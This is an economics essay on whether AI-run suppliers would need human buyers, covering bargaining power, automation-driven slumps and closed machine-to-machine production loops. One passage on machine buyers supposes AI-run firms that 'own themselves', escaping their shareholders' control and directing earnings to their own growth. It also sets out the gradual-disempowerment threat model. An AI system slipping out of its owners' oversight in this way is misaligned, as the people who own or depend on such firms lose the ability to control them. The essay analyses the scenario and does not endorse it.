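# Would AI-run suppliers need human customers?

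## What makes a supplier depend on its buyers

An AI-run supplier is a firm in which AI systems make the production and business decisions, whoever owns it. If such firms come to produce most goods, people will depend on them, but it is less clear whether the firms would depend on people. This matters because much of the protection ordinary people have in a market economy comes from somebody wanting their money or their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they could not run without human participation, and that this reason for serving people weakens once machines can replace them. Today's economy still relies on people as both buyers and workers. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything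 a country produces for final use), and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor.

Suppose a town buys its electricity, food and software from AI-run firms, and the power company doubles its price. The town could respond by withholding things the company needs. Households and the council could stop paying their bills. Some residents may still work for the company, repairing lines after storms, and they could stop working. The town or its landowners may control the land under the substation, the river water that cools the generators, or materials the company builds with. The company may also need people for its legal standing, the recognized capacity to own property, make contracts and go to court, which it has only because human legislatures and courts grant it.

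Each of these gives the town leverage only to the extent that the company would be worse off without it. If neighboring towns will buy the electricity at the same price, the company loses almost nothing when the town stops paying. A line crew is an essential input, meaning that production stops without it and no substitute is yet available, but it will no longer be essential once machines can do its work.

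When one town stops buying, the company sells to the next, but if every person stopped buying, it could sell only to other AI-run firms. Most of the disagreement is about whether those firms would be enough.

### Power as the other side's need

Dependence is how much one side would lose if the trade stopped, given its best alternative. A party's fallback (economists say "outside option") is what it gets without a deal. When both sides would lose a lot, the dependence is mutual. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose by walking away. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free online textbook, defines a similar concept, "economic rent", as the difference between what someone gets from an action and what they would get from the next-best alternative. CORE Econ treats bargaining power as an advantage in securing a larger share of these rents.

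In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so calling a person or group "powerful" means little without saying over whom. He wrote this as an equation, Pab = Dba, meaning that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. He defined A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls as B can more easily get it elsewhere, allowing for what B would give up by switching. A second equation, Pba = Dab, sets B's power over A equal to A's dependence on B. Two parties can therefore have a great deal of power over each other while neither has an advantage.

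Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They take turns, and neither dominates. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B wants to play as much as before, but A now has another playmate. Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to get his way, perhaps without either child understanding why. The town could end up in B's position, since its residents might pay as promptly as ever and still lose influence over the power company because it has found another customer.

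Emerson uses the equations to derive exactly four ways the weaker party can restore the balance. Three apply easily to the town. It can reduce its demand by insulating its houses, find another source such as its own solar panels, or join with other towns so that the company cannot sell to one when another refuses. The fourth way is to make the stronger party want something that only the weaker one can give. Emerson's example is status, which is easy to give and which people value highly. It is hard to say what would take the place of status for a firm run by software. Legal standing may come closest, though a firm would value it for its uses.

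The rule gives directions and no amounts. Emerson left open, as something to find out by observation, how wanting and availability combine.

Albert Hirschman had already developed a version of the same idea for countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), to explain how Nazi Germany had turned ordinary commerce with its smaller neighbors into political influence. The more a country gains by trading with a partner, the more it stands to lose if the partner breaks off, and the more it will concede to prevent that. Each side's influence depends on how hard both would find it to do without the other or to switch. Germany and Bulgaria both gained from their trade, but Germany could have ended it much more easily. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 percent of German imports.

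Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also described a "supply effect", the use of trade to build up a country's own resources. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian writing at interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect again in governments' stockpiling of rare earths and their push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Those governments are paying to improve their fallbacks.

Decades later, Hirschman thought he had made the small country's position look too hopeless. His 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry* argued that unequal trade also produces unequal attention. The small country thinks about the relationship all the time and the large one hardly ever does, so the small one may escape its dependence. This is a fair point about foreign ministries, but it applies less well to AI-run suppliers, which might watch ten thousand small customers as closely as one large one.

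### What a better fallback does to the terms

Calculating amounts requires a rule for dividing the gain from a deal, and the standard rule comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash imagined two bargainers who are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he measured each one's gain relative to the outcome if they fail to cooperate. He proposed that their settlement should leave no other deal that is better for both, give them equal gains if their positions are symmetrical, and stay the same if some of the other possible deals are removed. He proved that the only settlement that meets all of these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two gains.

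Where money can change hands, and an extra dollar is worth about as much to a party at one end of the range as at the other, the result is simple: both sides make the same money profit. Each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, the surplus being what is left of the deal's value after subtracting both fallbacks:

seller's share = seller's fallback + ½ × (value of the deal − seller's fallback − buyer's fallback)

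Suppose a year's electricity contract creates a value of 100 for the town and the company to divide. Without the contract, the town could run old generators, which would be worth 10 to it, and the company could sell the power elsewhere for 30. The surplus is 100 − 30 − 10 = 60. Each side gets half the surplus on top of what it would have without the contract, so the company gets 30 + 30 = 60 and the town gets 10 + 30 = 40. This division gives the largest product of the two gains, 30 × 30 = 900. If the company got 70 and the town 30, for example, the product would be 40 × 20 = 800.

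Now the company finds a better alternative buyer, perhaps another AI-run firm with a data center nearby, and its fallback rises to 80. The surplus shrinks to 10, so the company gets 85 and the town 15.

| Seller's fallback | Surplus | Seller gets | Buyer gets | Each side's loss if the trade stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

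Every unit added to the seller's fallback moves half a unit from the town to the seller, until the fallback reaches 90. Past that point, no deal leaves both sides better off, and the town goes back to its generators. The town still gains from trading when the seller's fallback is below 90, since 15 is better than 10, even though it has little left to bargain with.

In the last column, the two sides always lose the same amount because of the equal split. This should not reassure the town much, since the same loss can be a larger share of what the town gets from the deal. If the company's fallback is 30, a break would take away three quarters of the town's share and half of the company's. If the fallback is 80, the town would lose a third of its 15, and the company about 6 percent of its 85. Money is also a poor measure of the loss of heat in January. Nash's shortcut works only if a dollar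 is worth roughly the same across the whole range, which isn't true for a household choosing between a high bill and a frozen house. Emerson's definition handles that case better because it counts how badly a party wants the thing.

The even split is an idealization. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) derives it from a different model, in which each player chooses how tough to be and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. Matched players divide the gain equally, but a player who is more averse to risk than the other gets less. A town that cannot risk a week without power is probably the more cautious party, so it may do worse than the 40 in the example.

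The order of moves matters too. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules* describes a polluting company, Bunker, that makes its worker a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. They have 220 to divide, and their fallbacks are a quality of life of 50 for the worker and a profit of 60 for Bunker. Bunker offers 51, just enough to keep the worker from leaving town, and keeps 169. When the worker's fallback rises by 30 to 80, Bunker has to offer 81 and keeps 139, so the worker gets the whole improvement. If they instead split equally what remained after both fallbacks, the worker would have started with 105 and gained only 15.

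If the power company can instead set a separate take-it-or-leave-it price for each town, this town gets slightly more than 10 whether the company's fallback is 30 or 80. A supplier that can already dictate its terms takes nearly all the gain even while it needs its customers, so needing them less makes little difference to them until it stops selling. Buyers who now get a good share of the gain have the most to lose when a supplier becomes more independent. What other buyers get depends mainly on their own fallback.

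### Sales to people and sales to other firms

How well a supplier can cope with losing a buyer depends on who else is buying. Final demand means purchases for use or enjoyment, such as a household's electricity or a loaf of bread. Intermediate sales are sales from one producer to another, as when a mill sells steel to a robot maker. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, makes nearly the same distinction. Its *Glossary* describes intermediate inputs as goods and services that are used to produce other goods and services and are not sold in final-demand markets.

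BEA's definition of final demand is broader than purchases for use or enjoyment. It counts private businesses among the final users, alongside persons, governments and foreigners, because it treats business investment as final. Steel that a robot maker buys is an intermediate input, but the finished robot is part of final demand once a factory buys it to use for years. An economy in which machines built factories that built more machines could therefore report large and growing final demand with no households in it. Because BEA's figure doesn't measure how much firms need people, the narrower definition is the relevant one here.

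Firms already sell a great deal to each other. Over the last three quarters of 2025, US industries bought intermediate inputs at a rate of about $22 trillion a year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Intermediate Inputs by Industry* (2026). Final sales, as officially defined, were $30.7 trillion for the year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross domestic product* (2026), so producers bought about 70 cents of inputs for every dollar of final sales. By the second quarter of 2026, the annual rate of intermediate purchases had risen to $23.6 trillion.

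Firms that sell to other firms still depend on households. A steelmaker's steel may go into family cars, and if families stopped buying cars, the carmaker would stop buying steel. People disagree about whether such a chain has to end with a person. It would not in a closed machine economy, a set of AI-run firms that make everything they need and could keep growing without selling to people or buying from them.

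### When the buyer is a machine

Talk of "AI customers" tends to run together three situations that leave people in very different positions.

In the mildest case, an AI system buys on a person's instructions. A resident tells a software assistant to keep the refrigerator full, and the assistant picks the grocer. The resident provides the money, and the orders stop when the resident stops paying. The grocer depends on that household about as much as before, though it now has to meet the assistant's criteria as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more of these choices, from recommending products to consumers to selecting suppliers for businesses, and they consider the shift a loss of human influence. They may be right, but the shift does not create a customer who could replace people, because the demand could still be entirely human even if software placed every order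 in the country.

The next case is an AI-run firm owned by people. Its software decides what to make, what to charge and where to buy steel. Suppliers can sell to this firm instead of to human-run buyers, meaning the people, firms and public bodies whose purchasing decisions people make. If it bids for the town's electricity, the power company's fallback improves, just as it did in the example. But the firm's profits go to human shareholders, who can spend them and are entitled to them even if the firm needs nothing from them. A retired shareholder who neither works for the firm nor buys from it still gets the dividend. However, the shareholders may not live in the town, and people who own no shares don't benefit from the profits unless a government taxes the profits and passes some of the money on.

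The last case is an AI-run firm that answers to no human owner. Kulveit and colleagues briefly raise this possibility, writing that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves". Such a firm could still have shareholders on paper, but they would be unable to replace its management, stop its spending or collect a dividend. Its software would direct its earnings, for instance into more machines. People would then have no claim on the firm as owners, and what they got from it would depend on what it still needed from them, what the law could make it pay, or whether its goals favored them.

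The same purchase can belong to any of the three. A data center that outbids the town for electricity may be serving families, earning dividends for a pension fund, or expanding itself. In each case, the power company's fallback rises by the same amount, and the electricity bill rises accordingly.

People take four main positions on whether AI-run suppliers would need human customers. The first is that they would, because a chain of firms selling to firms must end with somebody who wants the product for its own sake. The second is that machines can be each other's customers, so AI-run firms could keep investing and growing even if households bought nothing. The third is that people's payments matter less than the other things they hold, including their labor, their land and materials, and the law that lets a firm own property. The fourth is that ownership matters more than being needed, since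 people with a secure share in the firms have an income even if the firms don't need them.

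## The case that production needs human consumers

Firms need buyers, and in the United States households do most of the buying. Consumer spending made up 67.9 percent of GDP in 2024, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The share was 68.2 percent in September 2025, according to YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which republishes official data.

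Most households get their money from work, so a wage is a cost to the firm that pays it and a source of sales for other firms. A firm that replaces its workers with machines cuts its costs, but it also takes income away from people who buy things, and the machines don't earn wages to spend in their place.

In the strongest version of the argument, firms might all foresee the slump and still lay people off, because each firm keeps everything it saves on wages while most of the lost sales fall on other firms. On this view, AI-run suppliers would depend on human customers whatever their software's goals, because a firm that can make anything cheaply still has no business if nobody can pay.

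### A slump that begins with layoffs

The best-known version of the argument is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a piece of financial fiction that the investment research firm published in February 2026. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic crisis. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to explore a risk that the writers thought others had neglected.

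In the story, the trouble starts with software companies. AI coding tools become so good that large customers can demand discounts by threatening to build their own programs. Software companies also charge by the number of users, so a client that lays off 15 percent of its staff cancels 15 percent of its licenses. The software companies respond by laying off their own staff and spending the savings on AI.

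The same thing then happens across office work. Laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers earn less, and they protect their profits by buying more AI and laying off more people. One product manager who earned $180,000 loses her job and drives for Uber for $45,000. People like her crowd into lower-paid work and push down wages there, and those who still have office jobs save more in case they are laid off too.

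In CitriniResearch's scenario, white-collar job losses take two or three quarters to reduce consumer spending because well-paid people have savings. The drop is then large because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of that spending. CitriniResearch assumes that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. In the scenario, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the stock market is 38 percent below its peak, and labor's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 percent.

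The memo calls the problem "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. In its example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but doesn't spend money on lunch or other consumer goods as they did.

Ordinary recessions tend to correct themselves. For example, builders who have built too much stop building, interest rates fall, and construction picks up again. CitriniResearch saw no such correction in a downturn caused by AI, because companies pay for AI with the money they save on wages. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

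### Where the saved wages go

In that example, workers lose $30 million. AI companies receive half of it, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people and firms who now have the money spend less of it than the workers did.

The trading firm Citadel Securities made this its main objection a few days later, in *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises, at least one of these must rise too. Owners can reinvest their profits or spend them, and governments can tax them. Lower prices let people buy more with the same income. Citadel Securities also expected computing power to limit the pace of automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now, and the extra demand could raise its price until some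 people were cheaper than the machines. A lasting slump would therefore require much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of labor, very little new investment, no government response and no limit on computing power, all at the same time.

The accounting rule is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump, since output can fall to match spending. It also doesn't guarantee that anybody wants the goods, because national accountants count unsold stock as investment in inventories. The rule is a stronger objection to the idea of Ghost GDP. In June 2028 the memo's narrator insists that "the output is still there", and if so, somebody must be buying it or storing it. The memo identifies some of the buyers. In the middle of the recession, the big data-center companies are still investing $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, and the chipmaker Nvidia is reporting record revenue. That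 money circulates, though much less of it passes through households.

Lower prices help people who still have an income, but someone who has lost all of theirs can't pay even half the old electricity bill. Citadel Securities also recalled that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that productivity would bring a fifteen-hour work week, and that people instead chose to consume much more. But people could pay for that extra consumption because they had wages.

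Government payments are a better answer, since they turn people without wages back into customers. The memo includes a bill to do this, funded by borrowing and a tax on AI computing, but the bill stalls in Congress. Meanwhile, tax receipts run 12 percent below projections because most federal revenue comes from taxes on work. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether public money would arrive in time, and less about whether it could stop the slump. If it did arrive, households would have purchasing power because of political decisions, and firms' need for customers would have contributed little.

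Other commentators were divided. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong leaned toward Citadel Securities' view. Armstrong later allowed that history might give the scenario some support, after the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky wrote to him about the "Engels' pause". This is the economist Robert Allen's name for a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The episode supports the scenario's claim that workers would miss out on growth, but it counts against the claim that producers would run short of buyers, because British producers kept finding buyers for their growing output.

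Recent figures can't settle the dispute. US GDP grew at an inflation-adjusted annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and corporate profits rose by $206 billion, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But the scenario also has strong growth and record profits in 2026, followed by a recession in 2027. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). But personal income rose 0.7 percent that month and people saved more of it, so lost wages don't appear to have caused the stall.

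### Why each firm automates too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to explain why companies that can see a slump coming wouldn't hold back from automating. In the model, N identical firms sell in the same market, and at first people do all the work. A task costs a firm the wage *w* if a worker does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises with each further task, and *k* sets how steeply.

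Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the firms' goods. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of the lost wage, through new work or benefits. Owners, in the basic version, buy nothing in this market. Each automated task therefore reduces the market's total sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms sell the same amount at the same price, so each receives 1/N of total sales and bears 1/N of any loss. A firm that automates a task loses ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. It goes on automating until the saving on the next task, minus its own share of the lost sales, no longer covers the cost of fitting AI in. The share of tasks it automates is

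α (each firm for itself) = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms chose together to make their combined profit as large as possible, they would count the whole loss:

α (all firms together) = (s − ℓ) / k

Competition therefore pushes automation too far by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, even from the owners' point of view.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with seven firms and AI that costs 30 percent of the wage. Workers spend half their income in the firms' market, and those who are displaced recover 30 percent of their lost wages. If the wage is 1 and *k* is 1, automating a task saves 0.70 and reduces sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. Each firm bears only a seventh of that loss, or 0.05, so firms acting separately automate 65 percent of tasks, compared with the 35 percent they would choose together.

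| Tasks automated | Change in profit, per task | Workers' income, per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35% (all firms together) | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| 65% (each firm for itself) | +0.016 | 0.545 |

Workers and owners both do worse when every firm automates 65 percent than when every firm automates 35. But if one firm stops at 35 percent while the other six go to 65, it still loses the sales that their layoffs destroy, and it gives up some of its own savings. Its profit falls 0.029 below where it started, whereas matching the others would have put it 0.016 above. Automating 65 percent is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, so a voluntary agreement to hold back would not last. More competitors make the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage its own layoffs cause. A monopolist would choose 35 percent, and with a very large number of firms, each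 would choose 70.

Their remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the firm's rivals lose:

τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Here the tax is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. It cuts the saving on a task from 0.70 to 0.40, and after subtracting the firm's own 0.05 of lost sales, automation stops being profitable at 35 percent. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm decides and so leaves the most profitable choice unchanged. A universal basic income raises living standards, but it does not discourage automation either, because it raises sales by the same amount however many workers a firm replaces. Retraining and wage insurance help because workers who recover more of their lost income keep buying more.

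The model proves less than the paper's title suggests. In the basic version, the firms produce the same amount regardless of demand, and the price falls until everything sells. Weak demand therefore reduces their profits but not their output. The profit and income figures also leave out the benefit of lower prices to anyone who still has money.

### Whether needing customers gives customers power

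Even if AI-run suppliers need human customers, the argument must still show that customers can use this need to get something. The power company in the earlier example may need households in general to have money, but that doesn't mean it needs the households in this town or will spend anything to keep them solvent. In the model, a firm takes account of only 0.05 of the 0.35 in sales it destroys, and with thousands of firms, that 0.05 would be close to zero. The general need for buyers therefore doesn't restrain any single firm unless buyers or a government can make it bear the full loss it causes.

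Even firms that acted together to protect their customers would have less reason to keep people on the payroll as AI improved. If AI cost nothing, automating a task would save the full wage of 1, and the seven firms would jointly automate 65 percent of tasks. If fitting AI into the business also cost half as much, they would jointly automate everything. Keeping a worker would cost them 1 in wages and preserve only 0.35 in sales, so they would lose money by paying people in order to have customers.

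The proposed tax has the same limit, because it is set at the level that suits the owners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose this benchmark to show that there is a case for intervention even if workers' welfare counts for nothing. They also describe a planner who cares about workers' income. With the numbers above, a planner who valued a dollar of that income as much as a dollar of profit would allow no automation. That planner ignores the benefit of lower prices, so the result is hardly a recommendation, but it shows how much the owners' interest in having customers can differ from the workers' interest in having an income.

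A slump that hurts both sides doesn't give households bargaining power either. In CitriniResearch's story, households stop buying because they have run out of money, so they can't offer to start buying again in return for better terms. People in the story try to apply pressure in other ways. Protesters blockade the offices of AI companies for three weeks, and some politicians propose giving the public a claim on the returns from AI.

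The Great Depression shows that consumers' share of GDP is a poor measure of their power. Household spending reached 81.8 percent of US GDP in 1932, the highest figure in FRED's annual series, which starts in 1929, because business investment had collapsed. By that measure alone, American firms depended on households more than ever, yet millions of people were out of work and in no position to demand anything from those firms.

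### When someone else does the buying

The consumer share fell from 71.9 percent in 1939 to 48.4 percent in 1944, while the government bought ships, aircraft and ammunition. Factories produced far more than they had before the war, so production evidently doesn't need households to do most of the buying, as long as somebody with money does. But the wartime buyer was a government run by people, and it needed millions of workers to fill its orders. An economy of AI-run firms might have neither a buyer run by people nor a need for human workers.

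Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider whether owners' spending could replace workers' spending. Ignoring the cost of integrating AI, each automated task cuts workers' purchases by 0.35 and adds 0.70 to profits before any change in sales. If owners spend half their profits on the same goods, their purchases replace all the lost sales, though the displaced workers still don't recover their wages.

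That calculation doesn't depend on the spender being human. An AI-run firm that spent half its profits in the same market would support sales as well as a shareholder who did the same. In practice, though, the firm would buy different things. A robot maker could replace the human customers of a power company, a steel mill or a warehouse builder, but not those of a bakery, because it has no use for bread. The argument from collapsing demand is therefore strongest for suppliers of things that only people use. Even then, the bakery may keep serving people only until its owner finds a more profitable use for the building.

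Investment already drives much of the growth in the United States. Private investment, which includes housing and inventories, added 3.74 percentage points to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026, and consumer spending added 2.78, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026). Trade subtracted 3.21 points, as imports rose and exports fell, so a good part of the extra buying went to producers abroad. In the government's first estimate for the quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, and consumer spending at 3.8 percent, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

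Production still depends on households. Consumer spending remains by far the larger part of GDP, and a company that builds a data center usually depends on households further down the supply chain, as the steelmaker does.

But in a closed machine economy, household spending could collapse while production carried on. Output that looks like Ghost GDP to people in the town would be ordinary revenue to the firms. Economists were already disputing between 1901 and 1925 whether investment can keep growing in this way with no consumer at the end of the chain.

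## The case that machines can be each other's customers

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued that production creates its own market. He published the mature version of his theory in two German books, in 1901 and 1905. He started from Karl Marx's diagrams of a growing economy, which split production into two departments. One makes means of production, such as coal and machines, and the other makes consumer goods. When a factory owner replaces workers with a machine, people buy less bread and clothing. But another firm has to build the machine, which also needs fuel and lubricating oil, so demand for means of production rises. Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that everything finds a buyer as long as each branch of industry expands in the right proportion to the others, and that total demand can grow while people consume less.

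The idea is taken to its extreme in a passage by Tugan-Baranovsky that the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin (1925) later quoted in full in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. Tugan-Baranovsky imagined machines replacing every worker but one. That worker would keep the machines running, and they would make new machines and consumer goods for the owners. If the owners chose to consume less, industry would make more coal and iron instead, and use those to produce still more the next year, until the minerals ran out. He admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense but insisted it was true. If software replaced the last worker too, his example would be close to a closed machine economy.

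Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), replied that Tugan-Baranovsky had mistaken an arithmetical exercise for evidence about the world. His whole proof was Marx's diagram with different figures, and she wrote that this sort of growth can continue on paper until the ink runs out. The one fact he could point to was that industries making machines and materials were growing faster than those making consumer goods. Luxemburg quoted a simpler explanation from her fellow Marxist Karl Kautsky. A peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen, whereas hundreds of firms now contribute to one shirt by producing raw cotton, rails, steam engines and so on. Firms may therefore sell more to each other only because more of them are involved in making the same shirt. This could also explain much of the $22 trillion of inputs that US industries buy in a year.

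Her criticism is fair, but a consistent set of figures in which every firm in the diagram can sell all it makes does show that a chain of sales doesn't logically have to end with a person. It remains to be seen whether any real technology fits the figures.

### Pointless or impossible

Bukharin thought Tugan-Baranovsky had to choose between two accounts of how industry uses its coal and iron. If industry also uses them to run textile mills and breweries, then more coal and iron must eventually mean far more cloth and beer, and a collapse will follow if nobody buys them. If industry uses coal and iron only to make more coal and iron, the output never reaches a consumer. Bukharin wrote that ordering the last worker to do this would have the same economic importance as forcing him to "spit at the ceiling all day long".

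Tugan-Baranovsky also asked what could give such coal and iron any value. He accepted the Austrian economists' view that a means of production gets its value from the consumer goods it helps to make. On that view, coal and iron that never help to make a consumer good should be worthless.

Neither point shows that the loop would stop, and Bukharin himself conceded that a closed loop could not suffer a general glut. If coal and iron are used only to produce each other, too much iron means too little coal. A general glut, the kind of slump he expected in an ordinary economy, requires a consumer market at the end of the chain, where customers may buy too little. His remaining objection is that the loop would be pointless, which would halt production only if the people in charge chose to stop it for that reason.

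The Polish economist Michał Kalecki defended Tugan-Baranovsky on this point in a 1967 essay, reprinted in *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1991). Firms under capitalism produce for profit, so making coal and steel in order to make more coal and steel is as reasonable for them as baking bread, if it is profitable. Kalecki criticized Tugan-Baranovsky instead for treating a possibility as a fact. Firms can sell their output only if they keep investing enough, and nothing guarantees that they will.

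Kalecki gave an example in which firms' equipment grows by 4 percent a year while 3 percent of it wears out, so they invest 7 percent of its value each year. Sales also grow by 4 percent, and everybody's plans work out. Then the owners turn cautious and invest only 6 percent. Investment has fallen by a seventh, the firms that make equipment lay people off, and sales across the economy drop by about 14 percent relative to capacity. With machines idle, the owners now think even 6 percent is too much. Kalecki saw no reason why the economy should return to its earlier growth path. He thought that growth needed a further push, above all from new technology, because a firm that invests today expects an advantage over rivals who bought their machines earlier.

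AI-run firms could fall into the same trap if their software cuts investment whenever sales look weak. In such a slump, spending by human customers would help by putting idle machines to work, but so would spending by any other buyer, including an AI-run firm building a better machine.

### Steel and mining robots

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described a similar economy with robots. In his example, a company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines and software. An investment fund run by algorithms buys its shares. Its batteries used to go into a suburban mother's car, but now they go into trucks that carry raw materials. If this happened everywhere, Alexander wrote, the economy could keep building mines and factories but would be "utterly pointless".

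Alexander then reduced the idea to two firms. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells its product for money or trades it for the other's product, and they could go on like this even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Whether the two firms can grow depends on how much of each product it takes to make the other. Suppose that a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to build, and that producing a tonne of steel wears out 0.3 of a robot. Ten robots then produce 10 ÷ 0.3 = 33.3 tonnes before they wear out, enough to build 16.7 new robots, which in turn produce enough steel for 27.8. The number of robots grows because building one uses up only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of a robot. If each tonne wore out 0.6 of a robot, building one would use up 1.2, and the firms would shrink no matter how much their customers wanted to buy.

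Now let people take some of the new robots each round for housework, or for anything else outside the loop. Starting again with ten robots:

| Share of new robots that people take | Robots left after one round | Robots left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 128.6 |
| 20% | 13.3 | 42.1 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 4.0 |

If people take 40 percent of the 16.7 new robots, or 6.7, ten remain and growth stops. Customers give an ordinary business a reason to produce more, but here each robot that goes to a household leaves one fewer to dig ore. Payment from the household changes the figures only if the firms can use it to get something that helps them make steel or robots.

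People can change the figures if they supply an input. If human mechanics maintained the robots so well that a tonne of steel wore out only 0.2 of one, ten robots would yield 25 new ones. The firms could give the mechanics up to 8.3 of these, a third of the total, and still have the 16.7 they would have had without them. The mechanics have some bargaining power as long as only they can do the work. Once the firms have a machine that maintains robots equally well and uses almost no resources, the most they would give up for human help falls from 8.3 robots to almost nothing.

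### Prices with no consumer

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), having first presented it at Princeton in 1932. In his model, any number of goods go into making one another, and firms can choose among any number of techniques. Consumption takes place only as part of production, as when workers eat, and firms reinvest all remaining income. Von Neumann proved that such an economy can grow steadily with its proportions unchanged. Output then grows at the interest rate, which depends only on the available techniques. As *Introducing Formalism in Economics* (2010) explains, prices cover the cost of production, including interest, regardless of what workers or producers prefer.

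The robot loop is small enough to solve by hand. Let making steel and making robots each take one period, and let both firms earn the same factor R on what they spend:

price of a tonne of steel = R × 0.3 × price of a robot

price of a robot = R × 2 × price of a tonne of steel

Substituting one equation into the other gives R² = 1/0.6, so R is about 1.29 and each firm earns a 29 percent profit per period. Over a full round of two periods, this compounds to 67 percent, which is also the loop's growth rate. A robot sells for about 2.58 tonnes of steel.

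So the steel has a definite price although nobody wants it for its own sake. This answers Bukharin's question about value as far as prices go, though the steel still does nobody any good. His question had mainly shown that Tugan-Baranovsky held two theories that did not fit together. Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist at Cambridge, later worked out prices in a similar way, from the techniques of production. Claudio Napoleoni, in *Sraffa's Tabula Rasa*, thought that economists lost a great deal by giving up a theory of value as Sraffa did, but that this was just as well, given the state of economics before Sraffa.

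Von Neumann's model avoids the hardest obstacles by assuming unlimited labor and natural resources, whereas real firms have to get ore and land from whoever owns them. His economy also contains workers, who eat because production requires their work. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model doesn't distinguish between producers and consumers. The model therefore shows that an economy can have prices, profits and growth without anyone who buys for enjoyment, but not that production can do without people.

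Michio Morishima added such buyers to the model in 1960. If owners spend a fraction *c* of their profits on themselves and *r* is the rate of profit, the growth rate is

g = r(1 − c)

according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption*. In the robot loop, *r* is 67 percent a round. Owners who spend half their profit on household robots take 20 percent of the output and cut growth to 33 percent. Owners who spend all of it take 40 percent, and the loop stops growing, as in the table.

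Sraffa's *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960) distinguishes basic from non-basic products, which helps to sort suppliers by how much their customers matter to everyone else. Roncaglia's *Basic and Non-Basic Products* (2009) defines basic products as those that enter directly or indirectly into every process of production. Steel and robots are basic in the loop, while racehorses and ostrich eggs, two of Sraffa's examples, are not. How firms make basic products helps to set prices and profits throughout the economy, but luxuries "have no part in the determination of the system" (Sraffa, quoted in *A Critique of Sraffa's Commodities*).

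Bread is basic as long as every industry employs people who have to eat. A bad harvest then raises the cost of steel, because steelworkers need bread much as furnaces need fuel. If machines did all the work, bread would become a luxury in Sraffa's sense, though people would need it as much as ever. The bakery could lose every customer without affecting the price of steel. Electricity would remain basic, because the machines run on it.

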